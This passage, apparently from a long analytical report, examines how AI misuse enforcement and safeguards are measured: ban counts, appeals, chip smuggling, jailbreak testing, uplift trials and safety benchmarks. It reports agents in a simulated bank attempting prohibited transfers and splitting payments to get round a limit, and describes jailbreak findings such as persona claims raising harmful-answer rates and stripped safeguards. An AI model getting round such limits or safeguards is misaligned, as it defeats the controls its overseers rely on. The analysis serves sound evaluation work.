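If one run in 100 reached that point, an 83% chance of attacking from there would mean 0.83 attacks per 100 runs. Testers can measure the chance of an attack from that point with far fewer runs by using replays than by starting from the beginning each time, so replays are a practical way to study rare failures. Testers still have to estimate how often a model reaches the dangerous point, and replays from one transcript will miss attacks that begin differently.

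## Banned accounts, smuggled chips and the measurement of AI enforcement

AI companies have far more cases of customer misuse to count than break-ins by their agents. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

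| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

### Why bans rose nearly eightfold

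More people may have been abusing Claude in 2026, but the service was also growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Bans per million dollars of revenue therefore rose only from about 595 to 700. The rate was 2,800 or more in late 2024, because Anthropic's revenue for that whole year was only $386 million.

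Growth in the business explains less of the increase in bans when the baseline is the second half of 2025. Between then and the first half of 2026, bans grew 7.9 times and revenue 4.7 times. Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure, because five customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, while many of the banned accounts may never have paid anything. The number of new accounts would be a better denominator, but Anthropic's reports don't include it.

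Better detection could also have raised the total. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company detects violations with classifiers, versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular kinds of misuse. The company can run several at once, so adding one can increase bans even if users' behaviour stays the same.

Some bans have nothing to do with harmful use. In 2025 Anthropic said it banned accounts for breaching its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 reports add breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude. The company may have widened the count or only described the same count more fully. Its help page also lists signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. A ban on someone in Shanghai who uses Claude to tidy a spreadsheet could therefore count the same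 as a ban on someone who uses it to write ransomware.

The region rules also changed in September 2025, when Anthropic barred any firm with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it was based. The company's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from China and other restricted places were still reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Enforcing the new rule would increase bans in late 2025 and 2026 compared with earlier periods.

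Repeat registrations can inflate the count much further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Banning all those accounts would add more than 24,000 to the count but act against only three companies.

Faster detection can increase the number of banned accounts without reducing the number of people who misuse a service. Suppose 10,000 people misuse Claude and each opens a new account whenever they lose one. If Anthropic takes three months to find each account, it will ban 20,000 accounts in six months. If it takes one month, it will ban 60,000, although the same 10,000 people are still misusing Claude.

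Without a breakdown by reason, the eightfold rise is weak evidence that misuse grew. The most useful breakdown would separate accounts that Anthropic banned for harmful conversations from those it banned at registration. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026), a Chinese article critical of the bans, describes a user who lost an account 15 minutes after creating it, before sending a message. One anecdote can't show how common such bans are, but they could be very numerous if Anthropic was blocking automated sign-ups.

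Anthropic's child safety reports are a little easier to interpret because the company now separates them by detection method. It sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 5,005 pieces of content in the previous six months, though the change of unit makes the comparison inexact. A classifier for previously unknown abuse images produced 2,018 of the reports, so it accounts for at most about a fifth of the increase. Another 12,614 came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images. That method should detect a fairly steady share of known images, so people probably uploaded more of them, unless Anthropic began scanning more of its products.

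### Mistaken bans

Successful appeals rose from 1,700 to 42,000 between late 2025 and early 2026, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

The 42,000 reversals are roughly a minimum for mistaken bans, since reviewers have little reason to restore an account that broke the rules. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, the true number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because someone wrongly banned has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many accounts. But some people with a good case may give up or lose their appeal. The Chinese article reports complaints that some users could not find an appeal form and others were refused without a specific reason.

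Human review does not prevent every mistake. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts. Anthropic told the firm that staff had checked the automated signals before the ban. It later restored access, and Belo's technology chief said the ban had been a false positive. He seemed to credit the reversal to his public complaint on X, so it may not be counted among successful appeals.

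Anthropic could estimate what share of its bans are mistaken by having independent reviewers examine a few thousand randomly chosen bans, including those that nobody appealed. The sample would also show how many bans involved serious misuse.

### OpenAI's disrupted networks

OpenAI counts networks of accounts that work together. In its October 2025 threat report, the company said it had disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A running total can't fall, so its growth doesn't show whether misuse is becoming less common. The total also depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs, which cases it publishes and how it separates one network from another.

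OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how hard it can be to count networks. The report describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, and gives no running total. One group wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked the second group to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. An analyst could reasonably count two networks, or three if the X accounts are treated as a separate one.

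Banning ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped the extra accounts from posting, because none of them appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT. X seems to have suspended them independently.

OpenAI assessed the outcome of these campaigns with the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation by how far its content spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Both campaigns received the lowest of the six ratings because they stayed on one platform and attracted little or no visible engagement. The ratings are more informative than the number of networks, but they also suggest that the bans prevented little harm, unless the campaigns would otherwise have grown.

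A list of every network's rating would be even more useful. If OpenAI disrupted 20 networks each year and the number that reached real audiences fell from eight to two, the total would stay the same while the apparent harm declined. The list would still omit undetected campaigns, which might include the most successful ones.

### A share of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). They rated each user from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They concluded that more people were using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carried more risk.

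The data cannot show that the number of attackers grew, because the 832 accounts are not a random sample of banned accounts or of attackers. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), they were the accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. They amount to less than 0.04% of the 2.14 million accounts Anthropic banned in 2025 alone.

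The share of high-risk users among documented attackers can rise while misuse stays the same. This would happen if investigators documented fewer low-risk attackers in the second half of the year, perhaps because they were busy with serious cases.

| | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers using the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers using the model | 200 | 200 |
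| Low-risk attackers documented | 200 | 80 |
| Higher-risk attackers documented | 100 | 100 |
| Higher-risk share of documented attackers | 33% | 56% |

The true share of higher-risk attackers is 17% throughout. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise they found, but they also point to a change in what attackers asked for. Requests for help identifying accounts inside a target's network rose 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell 8.6%. These figures add useful detail about the cases, but they come from the same selected accounts and could have the same bias.

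Part of the increase may well be real. AI models improved during the year, and a model that contributes more to an attack raises the user's score even if the user is no more skilled. Comparing scores for similar requests to older and newer models would help separate this effect from changes in who was caught.

Next year's figures will be harder to compare with this year's. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is using the results to improve its detection of techniques associated with high scores. If detection improves, high-risk users will make up a larger share of the accounts Anthropic bans, whatever happens to their share of all attackers.

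The study is much better evidence about what attackers do with Claude. Of the 832 users, 560 sought help writing malware, while only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network they have broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A company can use these figures to decide which behaviour to investigate first without knowing how common each behaviour is among all users.

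### Published estimates of prevalence

OpenAI has shown that an AI company can publish estimates of how common a kind of conversation is. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

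Estimates of how common a problem is depend heavily on whether they count messages or people. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A distressed person may send hundreds of ordinary messages in the same week, which lowers the share of messages showing these signs but not the share of people. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could significantly change its estimates because such conversations are rare. Reviewers' mistakes create the same problem for social media companies.

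These figures measure distress among users, and most of it probably began outside ChatGPT. If more distressed people turned to ChatGPT and received good advice, the figures would rise while harm fell. To judge the safety programme, evaluators also need to know how ChatGPT responded and what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI reported that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. Because the company chose hard cases, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

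EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports a figure published by Anthropic: customers who had broken its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026. If the same share applied to the first half of the year, these customers would have brought in between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion in that period.

The 5% to 7% estimate is most useful for showing how much money Anthropic could lose by enforcing its rules. It does not measure the share of use that is harmful, because one large company in a restricted region may spend more than thousands of fraudsters on free accounts. A customer's harmless use may also count towards the total once that customer has broken a rule. And the estimate can cover only violations that Anthropic knows about or can infer.

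Anthropic launched its reports with five measures, which it called a starting point: banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to NCMEC and government requests for data. None of them estimates how common misuse is. Its European report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the relevant EU law, and the company says the official template does not always suit this kind of service. For the 832 cyber accounts, it removed identifying details to keep the people involved anonymous.

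These are reasonable explanations for leaving out individual cases or filling in a form awkwardly, but weaker reasons for not publishing a prevalence estimate, which needs no names and no details that would help an attacker. Reading a random sample of private conversations raises privacy concerns, but a company could have a language model do most of the labelling, as Pinterest does. OpenAI's mental health figures suggest the obstacles are manageable.

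Victims' losses are closer than counts of banned accounts to the harm that bans are meant to prevent. The FBI's 2024 *Internet Crime Report* put reported losses at $16.6 billion, a third more than in 2023. But investigators often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, let alone which company's model. Losses might also fall because banks improved their checks, or rise because of scams that involved no AI. Investigators could better estimate AI's role by asking victims for the messages they received and comparing losses in scams with and without clear signs of AI use. But sophisticated scammers would leave fewer signs, so the comparison would probably underestimate that role.

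### Where banned users go

A banned user can move to another model, so misuse of one service may fall while total misuse does not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Some have an alternative before they lose an account.

Competitors also make switching easier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that within hours of news of the 2025 restrictions, the Chinese company Zhipu offered Claude users a kit for moving to its model, with 20 million free tokens (the units of text AI companies use to measure usage). Alibaba had made a similar offer after OpenAI restricted access from China in 2024. These offers show that the companies expected users to switch, but not how many did. Most of those users were probably doing ordinary work.

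Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines, are the hardest alternative to monitor because there is no account to ban. OpenAI found that Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise running such models locally. It could not tell why the two groups in its June report had chosen ChatGPT instead.

Suppose a company bans 100 fraudsters. Forty open new accounts with the same company, 25 move to a competitor, 15 run an open-weight model and 20 give up. The company can count 100 bans, but only 20 people have stopped using AI for fraud. The bans may still reduce harm by more than 20% if the alternatives are slower or less capable, or take time to set up.

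AI companies could measure some of this movement by sharing technical traces of banned accounts, such as payment details or internet addresses, and checking how many reappear elsewhere within a month. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic already shares such indicators with partners in government and industry. This count would be a minimum, because skilled attackers change their details and users of open-weight models leave no trace with any provider. Evidence from the attacks themselves, such as malware recovered from victims, would help fill gaps in the companies' records.

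### Prosecutions and estimates of smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in order to limit the computing power available to China's AI developers and military. Smugglers often get around the rules by having a company in a third country buy the chips and send them on.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling network. The department said the network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash.

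The importance of the case depends on how many chips were being smuggled in total. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an assumed $30,000 each, the $160 million in this case would buy about 5,300 chips, which is more than half of the lowest annual estimate but less than 4% of the median. The dates do not match exactly, but this matters much less than the uncertainty in the total.

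Prosecutions are also a slow indicator. The Gatekeeper shipments ended seven months before the announcement, so a rise in cases may reflect increased smuggling or hiring of investigators a year or more earlier. The value of a case indicates its importance better than the number of defendants does, but it can include both chips that reached China and chips that agents stopped.

One way to estimate the total is to compare the chips that went to a third country with those its data centres can account for:

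missing chips = chips imported − chips installed − chips in storage or legally re-exported

Suppose a country imports 200,000 chips, of which 10,000 are in storage or have been legally re-exported and between 130,000 and 170,000 are installed. Between 20,000 and 60,000 chips are then missing. An uncertainty of 40,000 is modest compared with total imports but large compared with the number missing. Some of the missing chips may be in data centres that researchers could not find.

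Reports from sellers provide a separate check. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the US tightened its rules that spring. A rack with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost up to about $489,000. If buyers had spent the whole $1 billion on these racks at that price, they would have got about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year at the same pace. This is compatible with the wide range for 2024, but sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several middlemen may advertise the same shipment.

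### What a black-market premium can show

The *Financial Times* also found that the B200 racks cost about 50% more in China than similar products in the United States. The premium is evidence that the controls raise smugglers' costs, but as with cocaine, the price also depends on demand.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 abroad and $45,000 on the Chinese black market. A Chinese company then releases a popular chatbot and needs more computing power, which raises the black-market price to $54,000. The premium rises from 50% to 80% even though enforcement has not changed, and smugglers now have more reason to bring in chips.

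The premium on smuggled chips can also fall because buyers can use a Chinese chip instead or rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad. A low premium could therefore mean that smuggling is easy or that few people need smuggled chips. The price comparison should also allow for missing warranties and technical support. If a supported chip sells for $30,000 and the warranty and support are worth $5,000 to a buyer, someone who pays $45,000 for an unsupported chip is paying an effective premium of $20,000.

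Changes in the law can raise or lower the premium. In April 2025 the US began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Buyers who lost their legal supply had more reason to look for smuggled chips, which could raise black-market prices even if smuggling became no riskier. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Legal sales would tend to lower the premium on smuggled H200s and reduce smuggling, while increasing China's computing power. Seizures might also fall, and an official could attribute all three declines to better enforcement.

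Analysts should therefore follow the price of one chip model at a time, note each change in the rules and look for separate evidence of the quantity sold. If the premium on a chip rises while sales fall and its legal status stays the same, tighter enforcement is a plausible explanation, though Nvidia might also have produced fewer of that model.

### Computing power available to restricted buyers

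The outcome that matters most for export controls is how much computing power restricted buyers can use. That includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and computing they rent abroad. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert the total into an equivalent number of one standard chip, such as the H100.

In this invented example, tougher enforcement halves smuggling, but buyers respond by renting more.

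| Thousands of H100 equivalents | Last year | This year with tougher enforcement | This year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Smuggled chips | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Domestic chips | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Rented abroad | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Total | 350 | 390 | 400 |

Smuggling has fallen by 50,000 chips, but the total is only 10,000, or 2.5%, lower than it would have been without enforcement. The total rose by 40,000 from last year, so a year-on-year comparison would make the policy look counterproductive. Rented computing may still suit the US government better than smuggled hardware, because a foreign data centre can cut off a customer, while chips are hard to recover from inside China.

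The total also leaves out how well buyers can use the chips. Ten thousand chips can train a large model together more easily in one data centre than scattered among small resellers. If enforcement breaks large shipments into small ones, it may slow the training of the most advanced models even if the number of smuggled chips stays the same. Analysts could test this by estimating the size of the largest clusters that Chinese developers can use, alongside the national total.

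## Measuring AI safeguards and dangerous capabilities

AI companies also try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and running filters that block harmful answers. Testers check these safeguards by attacking them, and separately measure what a model could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed. Most of the resulting numbers still measure harm only indirectly.

### From testing hours to harm

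A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The table lists the usual measures in order, from measures of effort to measures of harm.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of adversarial testing | Time testers spent attacking the model | What they found |
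| Faults found | Weaknesses testers discovered | Weaknesses they missed |
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests the model declined | Other ways of wording the same requests |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that got a prohibited answer | Whether the answer was correct or useful |
| Severity of the output | How much damage the answer could help someone do | Whether they could get the same help elsewhere |
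| Uplift | How much more people achieve with the model | How many people will try |
| Realised harm | Deaths, injuries or losses | How much of the harm the model caused |

As with drug seizures, a higher count of faults can mean either a weaker model or better testers.

### What 210 benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched preprints and papers from major AI conferences for "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial", and kept English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new methods in further batches, but they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find the range of methods in use,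 but the sample is not random, and the researchers describe their counts as indicative.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Only two tested for unanticipated failures. Pass/fail rates were the main or only result in 166 (79%), so an insult and a usable weapon design could each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled justification for the levels.

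Testers use fixed tests partly because they can repeat them exactly on next year's model and compare the results. But a high score on known attacks is weak evidence of performance against new ones.

The review makes ten proposals for benchmark designers. Three would widen coverage. Designers should state which risks they leave out, search for new failures, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Three more would improve estimates of risk. Designers should weight failures by how often people make each kind of request, justify severity levels, and report uncertainty. The other four are to define what is being measured, record exact versions of models and prompts, test realistic use, and revise benchmarks with the people affected by the harms.

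The weighting uses a simple formula:

estimated frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request

Yu and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using prevalence figures from a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
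| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are four percentage points apart, but the estimated failures differ almost tenfold. (The paper's main table swaps figures for these two categories, so the figures here come from its appendix.) The formula assumes that the model refuses ordinary users as often as the test prompts. It also ignores severity, and one answer that helps someone plan a shooting could matter more than all 11,500 failures in the top row.

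Yu and colleagues also show how to get from a failure rate to a loss. In their example, a platform with 1,000 daily users faces lawsuits because people trick its model into breaching copyright:

0.6% failure rate × 1% of queries × 0.2% chance of legal action × 3.65 million queries × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

They round this to $10,000 and present it as an illustration, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks concern copyright. The figure is probably too low even on their own assumptions. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few awards that run to millions of dollars. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected loss.

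### Refusals, successful attacks and attempts

How often a model refuses can depend on who the user claims to be. The London-based organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that someone planning an attack would need answered. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. A tester who claimed only to be a terrorist would have greatly overestimated how well the models' safeguards work.

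The organisation's founder, Adam Hadley, said that a model with this pattern had been made "polite" rather than safe. He is right about anonymous users, since anyone can claim to be a researcher, but a company that checked researchers' identities could reasonably answer more of their questions.

All but two of the 134 models gave some useful information. This result looks much worse than the rates above because a single useful answer was enough for a model to fail. If each model faced all 627 requests and had an independent 0.5% chance of answering each, about 96% of models would fail.

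Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in early tests by the UK's AISI, models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times. If one success in five attempts counted as a successful attack, an attack that works 37% of the time would score 90%.

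A successful attack may still produce nothing dangerous. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report that an automated judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of 225 attacks. But one of the researchers found no actionable harmful content, and three other automated graders put the harmful share between 1.9% and 11.6%.

When a model acts as an agent, counting only harmful results can miss the model's attempts to cause harm, because a control outside the model may have stopped them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two open-weight models in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. In one version of the bank, software blocked violations, and in the other it recorded them but let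 them go through.

On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked violations, and completed one in 41% of cases when the software allowed them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley argue that measures based only on outcomes therefore hide risk.

The researchers' general argument is sound, but the gap between 82% and 41% is weak evidence for it. The two rates come from separate runs, and the lower one comes from the version without blocking, so blocking can't explain the difference. The researchers say that the agent saw the same information in both versions and that they removed randomness from its answers. Yet in their printed example, the agent splits the payment in one version and tries to send the full amount in the other. Some attempts may also have been arithmetic mistakes rather than deliberate violations.

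The case for measuring attempts is clearer with invented numbers:

completed violations = attempts × share of attempts that get through

Suppose one agent attempts a prohibited transfer in 80% of tasks, and a control stops 99% of its attempts. A second agent attempts one in 0.8% of tasks and has no control. Both complete violations in 0.8% of tasks, but if the control fails, the first agent's rate rises to 80%. The rate of completed violations measures current harm, but the attempt rate is also needed to show how much depends on the control.

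### The cost of defeating a safeguard

AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. Safeguards can therefore still be compared by how much effort testers need to break them, but no longer by whether testers succeed. That effort is a counterpart to the price of a drug, because it measures the burden on attackers without requiring anyone to count them.

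AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The time taken to find a jailbreak is evidence about the safeguard, although it also depends on the testers' skill, whereas the total time spent testing would be a measure of effort.

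The most recent exact time is six hours, for a different kind of misuse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took that long in spring 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final result, so the six hours apply to the earlier version. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, summarised by the security vendor Penligent, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

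The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single average for a whole model would hide that difference.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports testing four models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and estimates in dollars what it cost to jailbreak them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

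The last figure is a lower limit on what those testers would have had to spend, and a more skilled attacker might spend less. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that expert guidance led to roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search in the two weaker models. It also reports that Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks found with expert guidance in Grok 4.3, but had as many jailbreaks or more in every other area.

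An attacker who can use any of the four models will probably choose one that costs less than $300 to break. Making the best-protected model more expensive to break therefore reduces harm only if attackers need to do something they can't do with the cheaper ones.

The comparison with drug prices is weakest once someone has found a jailbreak, because that person can share it, whereas drug buyers pay for each purchase. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work at a total cost of $1,400, and 100 people use it, the cost is $14 per person. The developer can raise the cost again by fixing the weakness, so testers should also record how long a jailbreak keeps working.

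Fixes are much less useful for open-weight models, because people keep their own copies. Tech Against Terrorism reported that it could strip safety measures from leading models within three days, and that all 13 stripped models it tested failed.

Automation can also reduce the effort needed to break unchanged safeguards. AISI announced an automated attack method in February 2026, so the hours its experts needed in 2025 may overstate the time a well-equipped attacker would need now.

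### Uplift in the laboratory

A safeguard that is hard to defeat prevents little harm if the model wouldn't have helped the attacker. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Some of the 153 participants had AI assistance, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

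Those percentages match four successes among 77 people and five among 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the chance of success by nearly four-fifths or almost tripled it. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

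The trial is good evidence that AI did not make this work easy for novices, but it can't rule out a substantial increase from a low starting point. Because it used models from mid-2025, it also isn't a sound basis for estimating what the models of late 2026 would add.

AISI found a large effect at an earlier step, writing a plan for a virology experiment. Novices who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as novices who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, that odds ratio would imply that about 34% of the AI group did, which would make the AI group about 3.4 times as likely to succeed, rather than 4.7 times.

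The two results are compatible because people with a feasible plan can still fail to carry it out. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 10% to 34%, but only one in 20 people with such a plan can carry it out. The overall success rate would then rise from 0.5% to 1.7%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, we would expect about 0.4 successes without AI and 1.3 with it, and no statistical test could reliably detect that difference.

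### Four baselines for the same model

Uplift, like the effect of any programme, depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, 7% of novices complete a dangerous task using a company's fifth model with its safeguards in place.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Change with the fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | +5 points |
| The company's fourth model | 6% | +1 point |
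| The fifth model without safeguards | 20% | −13 points |
| A rival's released model | 7% | None |

The internet-only baseline shows what the model adds to a world without AI models. The unsafeguarded baseline isolates the effect of the safeguards, which remove 13 of the 18 points of uplift the model would otherwise provide. The other two baselines come closer to measuring what this particular release adds, but a company that relies on them can approve a large increase in uplift through a series of small steps.

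Suppose the company releases a model only if it raises the success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points over the previous model. Its first model raises success from the internet-only rate of 2% to 3%, and each later model adds another point. Every model passes, but by the eighth, success has reached 10%, five times the internet-only rate. Two companies that each compare their models with the other's latest release could reach the same level without either adding more than a point at a time.

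In a recent test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and asked models with their safeguards switched off to take control of part of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts.

| Model | Success rate in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
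|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newest model succeeded on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but each success cost about 60% less with the newest model. An evaluator who compared only the success rates of the newest model and its latest predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, would have reported no increase in capability.

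AISI's test does not measure the risk from the public version, which has safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also notes that the network had no human defenders, that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

When a model works with other software, evaluators also need to know what that software can do alone. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a small model, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the system's hand-built components, the model triggered none of the flaws and correctly pointed to the code behind only two. In the full system, another component also found the one flaw credited to the model, so the model seems to have added nothing.

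### Comparing risk with what rivals have released

The competitor baseline mattered in a dispute in June 2026. The US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that a jailbreak involving software flaws had prompted the order. Riegler and colleagues quote its reply that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June after its researchers tested the safeguards.

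Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that includes this comparison. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 4 on how much capability they add, how many tasks they help with, and how easy they are to find and turn into an attack. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with similar supporting software and no extra expertise. A rival's released model would seem to count as such a tool, so weak safeguards at one company could lower the measured severity of a jailbreak at another.

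There is a good argument for comparing a model with a rival's existing model. If attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model, a second source adds little harm, and restricting it inconveniences legitimate users. But the second source would become important if the rival later fixed or withdrew its model. Also publishing a comparison with what attackers could do using only the internet would show how far the total risk had risen, whichever company was responsible.

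The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released a first framework for rating jailbreaks of cyber safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A shared scale would make companies' ratings easier to compare if the companies also used the same baseline.

The defences that rivals already use can also set a minimum standard for safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which launched FAR.AI's leaderboard, proposes a standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. A company that falls short of it can hardly argue that the missing defences are impractical. The standard would still need testing against new attacks, because defences that every company uses may share the same weaknesses.

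## Choosing measures in advance and limiting manipulation

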